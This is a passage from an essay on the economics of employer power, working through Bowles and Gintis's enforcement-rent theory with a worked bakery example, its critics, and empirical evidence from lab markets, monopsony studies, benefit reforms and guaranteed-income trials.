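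In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that real firms are much like this. They thought it was a delusion that employers have any special power to give orders. In a passage that Palermo quotes in *Post-Walrasian Economics* (2016), they wrote that an employer can fire a worker "just as I can fire my grocer by stopping purchases from him".

But workers usually mind losing a job much more than grocers mind losing a customer. In *Contested Exchange* (1988) and a series of later papers, Bowles and Gintis attributed the difference to something that employment contracts leave out.

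### What the contract leaves out

In *The Revenge of Homo Economicus*, Bowles and Gintis (1993) call an exchange contested when one side supplies something with a quality that the other side values, the quality is costly to provide, and no enforceable contract fully specifies it. Effort at work is the main example. A court can easily find out whether a bakery paid a worker on Friday, but it would struggle to find out whether she cleaned the ovens properly on Tuesday, and the case would cost far more than a clean oven is worth. Bowles and Gintis criticised economists for describing a world in which "a handshake is a handshake", where people can be relied on to keep their agreements.

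Goods can be contested too. Bowles and Gintis (2000), in *Walrasian Economics in Retrospect*, cite a study of two markets in Thailand. Buyers can easily judge the quality of rice and buy it from strangers. The quality of raw rubber is harder to judge, and its buyers and sellers form long relationships based on trust. Labour is more like rubber, because its quality is also hard to judge.

If the court cannot make Ruth work hard, the bakery has to. Bowles and Gintis call the usual method contingent renewal. The bakery pays her more than she could expect elsewhere, checks on her from time to time, and keeps her on only while it is satisfied. The enforcement rent is how much more the job is worth to her than her outside option. Economists use "rent" to mean a payment beyond what someone would need to accept a deal.

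In 1937, Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because giving orders is sometimes cheaper than making a new bargain for each task, but he did not explain why employees obey. Gintis in 1976, Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz in 1984, and Bowles in 1985 all answered that employees obey because losing their jobs would leave them worse off.

### How large must the rent be?

Let V be the value to Ruth of having the job, counting everything she expects from it now and later, and let Z be the value of her outside option, counted in the same way. The enforcement rent is V − Z. Let u be what she gets from each week of the job after subtracting the cost of her effort, t the chance of dismissal in any week, and i the weekly interest rate at which she discounts the future. At the end of a week she has gained u, and she either still has the job or has lost it and must fall back on Z:

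(1 + i)V = u + (1 − t)V + tZ.

Rearranging gives

V − Z = (u − iZ)/(i + t).

The term iZ is the weekly value of the outside option, just as a savings account containing Z would pay iZ in interest each week. The top of the fraction is therefore how much better a week in the job is than a week outside it. Dividing by the bottom converts that weekly advantage into a lump sum, which is larger the longer Ruth expects to keep the job.

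Suppose Ruth would give up $20 of her weekly pay to be able to idle at work. Her supervisor rarely checks, so a week of idling raises her chance of dismissal by only 0.1, and she loses, on average, a tenth of the rent. She will work properly only if the rent is at least about $200. If the supervisor checks more often, so that idling raises the chance of dismissal by 0.5, a rent of about $40 is enough.

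A rent of $200 need not cost the bakery much each week. Suppose i is 0.001, or about 5% a year, and t is 0.01. A worker who does her job properly then still has one chance in a hundred of losing it in any week, perhaps because the supervisor makes a mistake. By the formula, the job must be worth $200 × 0.011, or $2.20, a week more than her outside option, after compensating her for her effort. If the job lasts only ten weeks on average, t is 0.1 and the figure rises to about $20, because people who do not expect to keep a job for long have little reason to fear losing it unless it pays very well.

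### Why some people are left without work

Z, which we have so far treated as fixed, depends on how easily Ruth could find another job. If every bakery pays a rent and a dismissed worker can immediately get a job at another bakery, she loses nothing by being dismissed, so the threat fails. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's analysis, each firm then raises its pay to make its jobs worth keeping, but the others do the same. Firms then hire fewer people, until someone who loses a job can expect to spend some time looking for the next one.

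In the bakery example, suppose that unemployment pay and free time together are worth $300 a week to someone without a job, and that she has a chance h of finding work in any week. Finding work gains her the rent of $200, so being unemployed is worth $300 + $200h a week. The bakery has to match that and add $20 for effort plus the $2.20. If job search takes twenty weeks on average, h is 0.05 and the wage must be about $332. If it takes two weeks, h is 0.5 and the wage must be about $422, which a firm that earns only $350 a week from each worker cannot pay. Such firms will keep hiring only until search time falls to about seven weeks, when the wage they need to pay reaches $350.

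An unemployed baker may offer to do Ruth's job for less. The employer will turn him down, knowing that at the lower wage the baker would have too little to lose and would idle. So some people who would gladly work at the going wage can't find jobs, even though there are many employers and no law or union keeps wages up. Bowles and Gintis say employers are on the short side of this market, meaning they can hire as many people as they want, while workers are on the long side, where some find no employer.

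Unemployment pay weakens the threat of dismissal. If the state raised unemployment pay by $10 a week, the bakery would have to raise wages by about as much to get the same work, or hire fewer people. In this theory, employers therefore have a reason to oppose generous benefits even if they pay none of the tax that funds them.

### What an employer can do with the rent

Bowles and Gintis define power as the capacity to influence others' behaviour to one's own advantage by threatening sanctions. In the Walrasian market, the bakery has no power over Ruth because it has no sanction to threaten. Once she earns a rent, the bakery has power over her because she would lose that rent if it fired her.

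By the same definition, a customer may have a little power over her grocer. If he makes a good profit on her weekly shopping, she may get him to stock better tomatoes by hinting that she will go elsewhere. But he has hundreds of customers and would lose only a few dollars, while Ruth would lose her only job. Alchian and Demsetz were right that both relationships end when one side walks away, but they ignored how much the other side loses.

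Ruth can also quit, and Hale thought that workers coerce their employers by threatening to do so. In the simplest version of this theory, her threat is empty because the bakery can replace her with an unemployed baker. That is an exaggeration for many jobs. As Dow recounts in *The labor-managed firm, Herbert Gintis, and me* (2025), Bowles and Gintis accepted that both sides may have something to lose, in which case each can threaten the other. If Ruth is the only person who knows how to keep a forty-year-old oven running, she can ask for quite a lot.

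The bakery pays the rent to get effort, but the manager may be able to use it for other things. Suppose he tells Ruth to paint his house on Sunday or lose her job. He can easily see whether she turns up, so she is certain to lose the job if she refuses, rather than facing a one-in-ten chance. She will do it if she would rather paint the house than lose $200, although the firm meant to buy only $20 a week of effort. The firm has a reason to stop him, since such demands make the job worth less to Ruth and give her less reason to work hard. But the manager gets the painted house, while the firm's owners bear the loss. Bowles and Gintis say in *Power* that when contracts are incomplete, people can use power in ways that make everyone better off, or to the disadvantage of those who have none.

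### Lenders and borrowers

Bowles and Gintis apply the same reasoning to loans. A lender cares how much risk the borrower takes, because the borrower keeps the profits if a gamble succeeds, while the lender bears much of the loss if it fails. The lender cannot easily observe the risk or write it into a contract, so he may offer a line of credit at an attractive interest rate and renew it only while he is satisfied. The borrower then has a rent to lose, while equally reliable people cannot get loans at all. Lenders are on the short side of the credit market, as employers are in the labour market.

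Loans differ from jobs in two ways that matter for the theory. A bad borrower can cost a lender far more than an idle worker can cost a firm, and the lender may discover the problem only after the money is gone, so the threat not to renew a loan works less well than the threat to fire a worker. Lenders can also ask for collateral. A borrower who pledges her own house has good reason to be careful even if the loan is no better than her next best option, so a rich borrower, unlike a poor one, can get credit on ordinary terms without having to please the bank.

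Bowles and Gintis use this to explain why wealth brings command over people as well as things. Employers generally need wealth or credit to stay in business, and lenders give credit more readily to people who are already wealthy. So the rich tend to end up on the short side of both markets. Managers are in between, because they have power over the workers they can dismiss but are subject to the investors who can dismiss them.

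### Raising V or lowering Z

An employer who needs a $200 gap between the value of a job (V) and the value of life outside it (Z) can either raise V by $200 or lower Z by $200.

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, modelled employers who gain power by making it worse for a worker to refuse them. An employer can spend money on "guns", their term for anything that has this effect, and the more he spends, the worse the terms the worker will accept. They found that coercion and effort reinforce each other, because a coerced worker works harder and an employer who wants more effort has more reason to coerce. Coercion always reduces their combined welfare, since the worker loses more than the employer gains. Better outside options reduce coercion, since workers who have them put in less effort and so are less worth coercing.

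In their model, a labour shortage makes coercion more profitable by raising the price of what workers produce, but it may also make coercion less profitable by improving workers' options elsewhere. This helps explain why Marx found employers turning to force in colonies where workers were scarce, while scarcity in other times and places helped workers gain their freedom.

V − Z is still useful for comparing the two kinds of employer, although Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model is not a version of the formula above, since it covers a single contract rather than a continuing threat of dismissal. If the mining firm raises Ruth's pay until she would hate to lose her job, she is better off than if the firm had never come to the valley. If it instead pays her badly but hires guards to drive dismissed miners off the common land where they used to graze goats, she may be worse off than if it had never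 come. Measuring only what Ruth would lose by dismissal could give $200 in both cases.

Many real practices both raise V and lower Z. A free company house makes the job more valuable, but a dismissed worker loses her home. If there are other houses to rent, the company house mostly raises V. If the firm bought up every house in the valley before offering them to its staff, it has also lowered Z, much as Zimmerman's dealer did by buying up the penicillin.

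### Is it coercion to threaten to withdraw a benefit?

The employer who only raises V is a harder case. Before Ruth takes the job, his proposal is an offer by the statistical baseline, because she can refuse and be where she was. After a year in the job, she expects her wages to continue. Dismissal would now leave her worse off than she would be in the normal course of events, so by the same baseline "work harder or I will fire you" looks like a threat. Her baseline has moved because she accepted his offer, even though his policy is the same.

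One could fairly object that, for the duties Ruth knew about, the threat was part of the offer from the beginning. She accepted a job that she would keep only if she worked, so the normal course of events includes dismissal for idling. The objection does not cover the manager's house, which she did not know about when she took the job. A moral baseline also separates the two cases, as it separates a boss who demands sex from one who demands work.

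The size of a worker's rent also doesn't determine whether she is coerced. A surgeon who earns twice what any other hospital would pay has a very large rent. She may work weekends she would rather have free because she fears losing it, so by Bowles and Gintis's definition the hospital has a lot of power over her. But she could leave and live very well, while a cleaner with a far smaller rent might be unable to feed her children if she left. By Garnett's test, the cleaner is more likely to count as coerced.

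For Bowles and Gintis, "power" is a broader idea than coercion and does not by itself imply a complaint. They say that using short-side power is generally Pareto-improving (it makes at least one side better off and neither worse off) compared with a contract that pays workers no more than their outside option. If the bakery could pay Ruth no more than her outside option, she would lose her $200 and the bakery would lose her effort.

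### Is the boss's authority just efficient?

In *Contested Exchange versus the Governance of Contractual Relations* (1993), a reply to the theory, Oliver Williamson agreed that firms give orders in a way that markets cannot, and criticised Alchian and Demsetz for denying it. But he explained authority by its efficiency. His work on transaction costs (the costs of making and enforcing agreements) holds that capitalist firms exist because they handle incomplete contracts more cheaply than the alternatives. On this reading, Ruth obeys the manager because both do better when someone is in charge.

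Bowles and Gintis answered that this leaves Ruth's obedience unexplained. A firm may have a chart of who reports to whom, but Ruth could ignore it if she could replace her job at no loss. Williamson could reply that her skills are useful only at this firm, so she would lose by leaving even if there were jobs for everyone. That is true of some workers, but the theory of enforcement rents also covers those whose skills any employer could use.

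An arrangement can be efficient and still give one side power over the other. A ship's captain, for example, has authority over the crew even when that authority saves them from drowning. Showing that both sides benefit is therefore not enough to establish what either could make the other do.

The arrangement is also unlikely to be fully efficient. Supervision uses up people's time, whereas higher pay only moves money from the firm to the worker, but the firm counts both as costs. In the example, closer supervision lets the bakery cut Ruth's rent from $200 to $40, which saves it $160 × 0.011, or $1.76 a week. The bakery will pay up to that amount to have someone watch her, even though she does no more work than before and most of the firm's gain is her loss. Bowles and Gintis showed that employer and worker could both do better with higher pay, more effort and less supervision if the worker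 could make a binding promise to work harder.

Williamson's side can reply that she cannot make such a promise, so this better outcome is not available. Bowles and Gintis agree that it is unavailable while information and incentives stay the same, but they think collective bargaining, cooperative working practices or a different distribution of property might change them. Whether capitalist firms are efficient then depends on how well the alternatives work, and worker-run firms are the obvious alternative to examine.

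### Why don't workers buy their jobs?

H. Lorne Carmichael raised a more technical objection in 1985. If a job at the bakery is worth $200 more than unemployment, the bakery could charge $200 for it. Unemployed people would then be no better off with the job than without it, so nobody would be unemployed against their will. Ruth would still work after paying, because she would lose the value of the job if she were dismissed. A bond that she forfeits if the firm catches her idling would have the same effect. Firms could also pay workers badly at first and well later, so that they in effect buy their jobs over several years. If firms rarely do these things, perhaps the jobs do not carry rents.

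One possible reason employers don't sell jobs is that workers can't afford the fee. Bowles and Gintis prefer another explanation, that selling jobs would offend people's sense of fairness and workers would retaliate by working less carefully. They cite laboratory labour markets in which generous pay led to more effort.

Dow found a third reason in his own model. A firm that has collected $200 from Ruth can dismiss her, however well she works, and collect another $200 from the next person. Workers would expect this and refuse to pay. Fees would fail even if every applicant were rich, because the firm cannot make a promise that workers would believe. Dow points out that worker cooperatives, which have no such temptation to cheat their own members, often do charge people to join. This fits his explanation well, but it is less clear how it fits one based on fairness, unless people see buying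 a share in a cooperative as quite different from buying a job.

Even if Carmichael were right, he would have refuted only part of the theory. A fee would take away Ruth's gain from being hired, and with it the involuntary unemployment. But the employer would still have power over her, because once she had paid the fee, she would have just as much to lose by dismissal as she would without it.

Dow's model also exposes an assumption that Bowles and Gintis mostly leave implicit, that a court will make the employer pay the wage but cannot make the worker work. Some employers do not pay, and going to court may cost a worker more than she would recover. Dow therefore considers a firm in which nobody can enforce an agreement, and each person keeps their word only because the others would otherwise leave. The firm can survive if the total gain from staying together is at least as large as the total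 temptation to cheat. But the owner could keep nearly all of that gain and still get the worker to work by paying her a bonus afterwards, which he pays because she would quit if he didn't.

Who gets the gain then depends on which side can replace the other. Dow modelled such firms in a labour market where employers can fill vacancies immediately and found that employed workers must receive a rent, as Bowles and Gintis had said.

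### Palermo's Marxist objection

Bowles and Gintis came from a Marxist tradition and thought they had strengthened the case for one of Marx's claims, but Palermo thinks they abandoned it. He argues that in their theory, employers have power over workers only because markets are imperfect. If information were perfect and courts cost nothing, employers would lose that power and workers would be free in the labour market. Yet a worker without property would still need some employer, as Marx had said, and better information would change only the terms she gets.

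Palermo adds that the theory gets the source of power backwards. Ruth earns a rent because the bakery cannot see what she is doing. The theory thus traces the employer's power over her to her strength as an individual, whereas Marx traced it to her class's lack of property. Palermo also objects that the theory makes power look like something the employer buys, as he might buy a machine to raise her output, and that the theorists worry far more about workers who cheat than about employers who do. Marx reported that British factory owners altered the factory clock to get extra work after Parliament limited working hours in the 1840s.

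The formula supports the point about strength. Suppose the bakery installs cameras that catch every moment of idling. Ruth now needs only a very small rent to keep working, so her pay falls until she barely prefers the job to unemployment. By Bowles and Gintis's definition, the bakery has almost no power left. But if unemployment means hunger, her position is dreadful, because the job is hardly better than going hungry.

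V − Z and Z therefore measure different things. V − Z is what Ruth would lose if this employer dismissed her, so it measures how much he can make her do. Z is how well she could live without him, which is what Marx, Cohen and Olsaretti cared about. Both are very high for the surgeon and very low for Ruth under the cameras.

Palermo is therefore right that Bowles and Gintis's theory does not explain why workers need employers in the first place, and its defenders should not claim that a market without rents would be free of compulsion. But their theory does explain why one manager can get his house painted and another cannot. Palermo's account does not, because everyone without property has the same need to work for someone. Palermo himself calls their theory a step forward from Alchian and Demsetz, who supposed that workers could leave without losing anything.

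His complaint about cheating employers applies more to the original theory than to Dow's version, in which owners keep their promises only when doing so benefits them.

### Firms that workers run

If the problem is that workers have no reason to work hard for someone else's profit, they might do better in a firm of their own. Bowles and Gintis predicted that worker-run firms, whose staff choose the management, would get more effort with less supervision. Members share the profits, so they gain by working harder and monitoring one another, and they may resent the work less. Bowles and Gintis thought such firms are rare because workers have trouble raising money. Most workers are not rich enough to buy a firm's equipment, lack the collateral to borrow the money for it, and do not want to risk their savings and their job on the same business. Worker-run firms would become common only if workers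 had enough wealth to bring down the cost of finance.

Dow reviews these predictions after thirty years and concludes that they have held up well. A French study from 2012 estimated how much worker-run and conventional firms would have produced with the same labour and equipment if each had used the other's methods. In most industries, the worker-run firms would have produced less, while conventional firms would often have produced more. The worker-run firms also often had fewer managers and supervisors, as one would expect if members watch one another.

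Worker-run firms also seem to last. In Uruguay between 1997 and 2009, they were 29% less likely to close in a given period than conventional firms. Most of the difference came from services, with no significant difference in manufacturing or transport. A French study published in 2023 matched new firms by the characteristics of the businesses and their founders, and found that the two types survived about equally well. So some of the advantage found elsewhere probably comes from the kind of people who start worker-run firms, or the kind of business they choose. Dow concludes only that worker-run firms survive at least as well as others in industries where both exist.

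The evidence on money is consistent with the theory. Among 90 British manufacturing industries in the early 1980s, high risk and high equipment costs discouraged new worker-run firms more than new conventional ones. A study of Italian manufacturers between 2003 and 2007 also found fewer new worker-run firms where risk and equipment costs were higher.

These findings don't prove that enforcement rents are the reason. Dow thinks worker-run firms are productive partly because their members trust the managers not to take advantage of them, and so share what they know and learn skills that are useful only there. That explanation doesn't depend on the threat of dismissal. But the findings count against the simplest efficiency argument, that conventional firms are common because they work better. Few people start worker-run firms, but those that exist mostly do well.

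Bowles and Gintis would blame workers' lack of wealth for the rarity of worker-owned firms, but Dow thinks that is only part of the explanation. Someone with a good idea for a business knows that it is good, but the workers she invites to join cannot tell it from the many bad ones. They will not pay much for a share, so she makes more by founding an ordinary firm and hiring them. Buying an existing firm has a similar problem, because the owners have an incentive to exaggerate its prospects, and a worker who spends months checking the accounts does all the work while her colleagues share the benefit. Both problems would remain even if the workers were rich and did not mind risk.

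This affects what could be done for someone in Ruth's position. Bowles and Gintis proposed subsidies to offset the higher cost of finance. Dow agrees that subsidies make sense where employees are gradually buying out their firm, but he doubts they would lead to many new worker-run firms. To create those, he favours federations of existing worker-run firms. Bowles and Gintis themselves cautioned that workers with their savings in one firm may avoid risky innovations that would benefit society, whereas investors who spread their money over many firms can more easily take such risks.

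## What does the evidence show about job rents, employer power and the ability to refuse?

Bowles and Gintis's theory predicts that when courts can't enforce workers' promises about effort, employers will pay them rents and threaten to let them go. This is hard to test in real firms, because those that can easily monitor their staff differ in many other ways from those that can't. Several economists have therefore built small labour markets in the laboratory, where they can change whether effort is enforceable and hold everything else constant.

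### Labour markets in the laboratory

In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) had people play employers and workers over several rounds. Each round, an employer offered a wage and asked for a level of effort. When nobody enforced the agreement, the worker could take the wage and do as little as he liked. Employers could make an offer to everyone or privately to one worker, so pairs who were happy with each other could keep working together.

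When contracts were not enforced, most trades began with a private offer. Employers punished low effort by ending the relationship, and the pairs that stayed together had high effort and generous pay. Linardi and Camerer (2010), in *Can Relational Contracts Survive Stochastic Interruptions?*, replicated the basic pattern with two groups of participants.

The experimenters set up that market so that it always had more workers than jobs. In *Implicit Contracts, Unemployment, and Labor Market Segmentation*, Altmann, Falk and Huffman (2010) let the employers decide how many people to hire. Their experiment had 240 participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn. Each market had 17 workers and 7 employers and ran for 18 rounds. An employer could hire up to two workers, so at least three people were out of work in every round. In half the sessions, workers had to deliver the effort they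 had agreed to, and in the other half they could choose any effort.

The numbers in the experiment show why an employer might leave a job empty. One worker making full effort produced 100 points, and two produced 140. The second worker therefore added 40 points, and his effort cost him only 18, so it was efficient to hire him. But suppose the employer has to pay each worker a wage w to get full effort. She earns 100 − w with one worker and 140 − 2w with two, so she does better with one whenever

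w > 40.

A worker paid 40 points gains a rent of 22 after subtracting the cost of his effort. If workers need a larger rent to work hard, the employer prefers to hire only one person, even though a second would gladly take the job.

When effort was enforceable, employers paid wages close to the lowest that workers would accept, and hardly anyone was out of work except the three workers for whom there were no jobs and a few who turned down offers. When effort was not enforceable, employers paid substantial rents, many hired only one worker, and unemployment was much higher.

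In the early rounds, employers who left a job empty earned more than those who didn't, and others copied them. Later, two kinds of firm made similar profits. Some kept one worker for a long time at a high wage, while others hired two, paid them less and replaced them more often. The second kind became profitable because its workers grew more willing to work hard for a given wage once many people were unemployed. This resembles Marx's view that the unemployed keep down the pay of those with jobs. The published version, *Contractual Incompleteness, Unemployment, and Labour Market Segmentation* (Altmann, Falk and colleagues, 2014), adds a model in which unemployment and a division between good and bad jobs can arise together.

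Job rents do not require unemployment, however. In *Competition and Relational Contracts*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2008) reversed the job shortage in their earlier market, so that 10 employers competed for 7 workers over 15 rounds. Anyone who lost a job could find another immediately. If everyone cared only about money, and knew that everyone else did too, workers would make the minimum effort and employers would pay accordingly.

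Many workers put in a lot of effort because their current employer would then offer them more in the next round than other employers would. Outside employers offered less because they expected less from a worker they didn't know. Effort was much lower when the experimenters gave everyone a new identity number each round, so that nobody could recognise an earlier partner. In the market without unemployment, lasting relationships were less common than in the market with it, and workers switched employers more often, but the market as a whole performed about as well.

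These experiments give good support to Bowles and Gintis's main claim, that when effort can't be enforced, workers receive rents and so have something to lose. They fit less well with the idea that power belongs to the short side of the market. With 7 workers and 10 employers, the workers were on the short side, yet employers could still influence them by threatening not to renew a good wage.

The experiments provide no evidence about desperate workers, because the students in Bonn took home about €25 each and losing a job for a round cost them very little. An employer can therefore gain this kind of power over people who have little to fear from unemployment, and hardly anyone would say the students were coerced.

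### How many workers leave when pay falls?

Friedman thought that a worker was safe from her employer if she could easily work for someone else. One way to test whether she can is to see how many workers leave when an employer cuts wages. In the Walrasian market, a bakery that cut wages by 1% would lose its whole staff. A bakery that can cut wages and keep most of its staff has monopsony power, the ability of a buyer to set the price it pays.

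The usual measure is the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, written ε. If ε is 2, a 10% pay cut loses the firm roughly 20% of its workers. Suppose each worker adds p to the firm's revenue and earns w, and the firm attracts L(w) workers at that wage. Its profit is (p − w)L(w). A firm that wants the highest profit raises the wage until the gain from attracting more workers equals the cost of paying everybody more, which gives

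w = p × ε/(1 + ε).

With an elasticity of 4, workers get 80% of what they add. With an elasticity of 1, they get half.

This power differs from the power that an enforcement rent gives an employer, though Ruth's employer may have both. Suppose she adds $600 a week to the bakery's revenue and earns $500, while her next-best option is worth the same to her as $450 a week in this job. She earns less than she adds, but she would still lose the equivalent of $50 a week by leaving.

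Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, measured the elasticity on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. If competition protects workers anywhere, it should do so there. VoxEU's *Monopsony in online labour markets* describes the site as having many participants, pay that is easy to see, and tasks that seem easy to switch between.

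One estimate of the elasticity came from using machine learning on a large set of advertised tasks to isolate differences in pay that had nothing to do with the work. The other came from reanalysing five experiments in which researchers had set the pay at random. Both were about 0.1, meaning that an employer who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of the work. By the formula, an employer who exploited this fully would pay about 9% of what the work was worth to him. Not every employer on the site will know the elasticity or set pay just to make the most money, so the 9% describes what employers could do more than what they do.

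These results pose a problem for Friedman, because workers on the site respond very little to pay even though it has plenty of other employers. The results do not show why. Some workers may take the first acceptable-looking task without searching for a better one, while others may like a particular task enough to do it for less. A worker who needs the money badly and one who is filling a quiet evening could both contribute to an elasticity of 0.1.

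Walmart, the largest employer in the United States, is a better guide to ordinary jobs. For *Power and Dignity in the Low-Wage Labor Market*, Dube, Naidu and Reich (2021) spent time with 87 Walmart workers and used what they learned to design a survey experiment with more than 10,000 others recruited online. They asked how the workers would respond to hypothetical job offers that varied in pay and conditions. In the paper's later version, the answers imply quit elasticities similar to other recent estimates and consistent with monopsony power.

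The workers were also willing to give up a significant amount of pay for "dignity at work". Among those whose jobs offered little dignity, pay had more effect on whether they quit, and less on whether they bargained, than among those who were treated well. So an employer may hear few complaints from the workers it treats worst, even though they are the most willing to leave for better pay. Hale thought workers exert pressure by threatening to withhold their labour, but these workers seem to exert it more by actually quitting than by asking for something better.

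Dube, Naidu and Reich also show in the Walmart study that a minimum wage need not lead an employer with monopsony power to make up the cost by worsening conditions, contrary to a common objection to such laws. This holds when the minimum is only slightly above what the employer was paying, and when the conditions in question and higher pay reinforce each other in attracting workers. Workers may then gain pay without losing something else they value, which makes the law easier to defend by Zwolinski's method. But the survey asked people what they would do, and someone who says she would quit for another dollar an hour may stay when she gets the offer.

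### Do workers know what they could earn elsewhere?

An outside option is not much use to a worker who doesn't know about it. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2021) compared what German workers thought they would earn at another employer with objective estimates. The workers relied far too heavily on their current wage. Those whose pay would change by 10% if they moved expected a change of only 1%.

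Suppose Ruth earns $500 a week at a bakery and could earn $550 elsewhere. If she is like these workers, she thinks she could earn only about $505. Her employer can keep her by paying slightly more than that, even if a dozen firms would pay her $550. In Jäger and colleagues' model, beliefs like hers keep workers in low-wage jobs and give their employers monopsony power.

The same mistake should reduce the power of an employer who pays well. If Ruth earned $500 at a generous bakery and could get only $450 elsewhere, she would expect about $495 and so underestimate how much less she would earn in another job. The threat of dismissal depends on the rent she thinks she has, so a bakery that pays a large rent may get less obedience for its money than Bowles and Gintis's formula implies. She may still fear months of unemployment, which is a separate part of the rent.

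When the researchers told people what similar workers earned, those people corrected their beliefs and changed their plans for searching and negotiating. This supports Friedman's view that alternatives protect workers, provided that workers know about them. It also suggests publishing wages as a remedy, which libertarians could accept because it doesn't require redistributing property.

Whether ignorance makes Ruth's choice less voluntary depends partly on what she is ignorant of. Olsaretti's definition covers someone who wrongly thinks she would starve without her job, but not someone who misjudges other wages by $45 a week and could live decently either way. For Garnett, the source of the false belief would also matter. An employer who told Ruth that nobody else was hiring, in order to keep her, might coerce her in his second sense if she believed leaving would make her destitute. An employer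 who merely benefits from her habit of judging other wages by her own does not coerce her in that sense.

### What happens when unemployment is easier to bear?

If employers can pay little because unemployment is so unpleasant, wages should rise when the state makes it less unpleasant. Economists often represent this with a bargaining model named after the mathematician John Nash. A worker who adds p to revenue and whose outside option is worth z a week receives

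w = z + φ(p − z),

where φ is the share of the joint gain that she manages to get. A dollar added to z raises her wage by 1 − φ, because the employer has to offer her more to keep her. Unemployment pay is only part of z, since an unemployed worker also expects to find another job, so a dollar of benefit should raise the wage by less than this.

Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, tested the prediction with four large reforms in Austria that changed the unemployment benefits some workers would receive if they lost their jobs. They followed the wages of people who had jobs at the time. The standard bargaining model predicted that wages would rise by between 24 and 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefit. The estimated rise was less than 1 cent, and the data ruled out anything above 3 cents. The result was the same for low-paid workers and for people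 likely to face long unemployment. It also held for people who had just changed jobs or had recently been unemployed, whose pay one would expect to be easier to change.

This counts strongly against the bargaining model. It is also a problem for the simplest theory of enforcement rents, which likewise predicts that better benefits raise wages, although that theory can be reconciled with the evidence in more ways. Employers might have accepted less effort or hired fewer people, which wage data alone would not show. A higher benefit would also do little to weaken the threat of dismissal if workers sacked for idling cannot claim it or must wait for it. But anyone who uses these explanations needs evidence for them, and can no longer claim that better benefits will obviously raise pay.

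Other employers may matter more to wages than unemployment pay does. Naidu and Yuchtman's evidence on the end of criminal penalties for British workers suggests this, though it is fragile. That reform made it safer to leave for another job, whereas the Austrian reforms changed the income of people without a job. If so, Friedman was right to stress competition, although the online evidence suggests that the presence of other employers does not guarantee competition.

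Even when unemployment benefits don't raise wages, they can help workers refuse an employer's demands. If Ruth could live for six months on unemployment pay, she might refuse to paint the manager's house, and he might drop the demand and pay her the same as before. The Austrian study looked at wages and did not measure demands of this kind.

### A thousand dollars a month

Unemployment pay usually goes only to people who have lost a job. A guaranteed income also goes to people who quit or never had a job, so it is a more direct way to help them refuse bad offers. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) reports the effects of giving 1,000 low-income people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. A lottery decided who got the larger sum, and nobody had to do anything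 in return.

The participants were between 21 and 40. Their household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%. The researchers combined surveys with employers' wage records and with time diaries that participants filled in on their phones. About 96% of participants answered the final main survey, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the results.

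The money led people to work somewhat less:

- Participation in the labour market was 3.9 percentage points lower than in the control group.
- Participants worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount.
- Their own income, leaving out the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower.
- A spell without work lasted 7.8 months on average in the control group and 0.8 months longer among those who received the larger payment.

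Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They showed more interest in starting a business, but the payments did not significantly increase the number who did.

Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions and found no improvement among people who received an extra $1,000 a month. This is the most important finding for the dispute over coercion, because if need forces workers to accept bad jobs, the extra money should let them wait for better ones. The estimates rule out wage gains of more than 60 cents, and gains in an index of job quality of more than 0.022 standard deviations, a tiny amount. Recipients were more likely to have applied for work recently but applied for fewer positions.

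Need may still have kept these people in their jobs. The average household had three members, and $12,000 a year is not enough to support three people in Dallas or Chicago, so most recipients still needed to earn. They also knew that the payments would end after three years, and someone who expects to need a job again has a reason to keep the one they have.

Cohen's story of the locked room suggests another difficulty, which is that a trial of this kind cannot show what would happen if every low-paid worker in Dallas could turn down bad jobs. Employers might have to offer better ones, or they might close. The trial helped 1,000 people scattered over 19 counties, so local employers had no reason to improve what they offered. A recipient could turn down a bad job, but she had the same jobs to choose from as before. The Austrian reforms affected many more workers at once, and employers there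 did not raise wages, but those reforms helped only people who lost their jobs.

Other trials have found even smaller effects on work. Vivalt and colleagues describe one that gave 400 low-income new mothers $333 a month and found no effect on whether they worked. Another, in Chelsea, Massachusetts, gave about $400 a month for nine months and found no significant effect on employment or hours. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, reviews 30 randomised American pilots with published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points. But only four of these pilots gave the payments to 500 or more people, so most were too small to be informative on their own. The trial in Illinois and Texas had larger payments and better records, so the fall in work it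 found is a more credible estimate of the effect of $1,000 a month.

These findings don't fully support either side. If need alone kept poor workers in terrible jobs, more of them should have moved to better ones. But those who think workers already choose freely should accept that some people stopped working or looking for work when they had a little more money, so they had been working partly because they needed it. Everyone who works for pay does so partly for the money, though, so this alone doesn't show that their earlier choice was forced.

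The guaranteed income trial gives a reason to value the ability to refuse work even when refusing does not lead to a better job. Recipients chose to take more time for themselves, a benefit that measuring wages alone would miss.

### Factory jobs that workers quit

Defenders of sweatshops often say that workers take the jobs because they are better than the alternatives. Bowles and Gintis's theory might lead us to expect that factory workers also earn rents and work hard because they fear losing them. In *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health*, Blattman and Dercon (2018) tested what such jobs were worth to people in Ethiopia. Working with five firms, they randomly assigned job applicants to receive a job offer, $300 and business training, or neither.

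The factory jobs gave people more and steadier hours, but the pay was low and the conditions risky. Most of those who took a job quit within months. After a year, people in the first group were no more likely to have work than people in the third, and they earned no more. They did have more health problems, and Innovations for Poverty Action's *Pros and cons of factory work, in new study from Ethiopia* (2016) reports that serious ones doubled.

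These workers mostly used the factories as a temporary safety net when something went wrong, and left as soon as they could. We would expect workers earning large rents to keep their jobs, so the enforcement rent does not explain why they worked there. The case is closer to Marx's account, in that people took the jobs because they had little else to live on at the time. But Marx expected workers who left one employer to need another, and many of these people went back to small businesses of their own.

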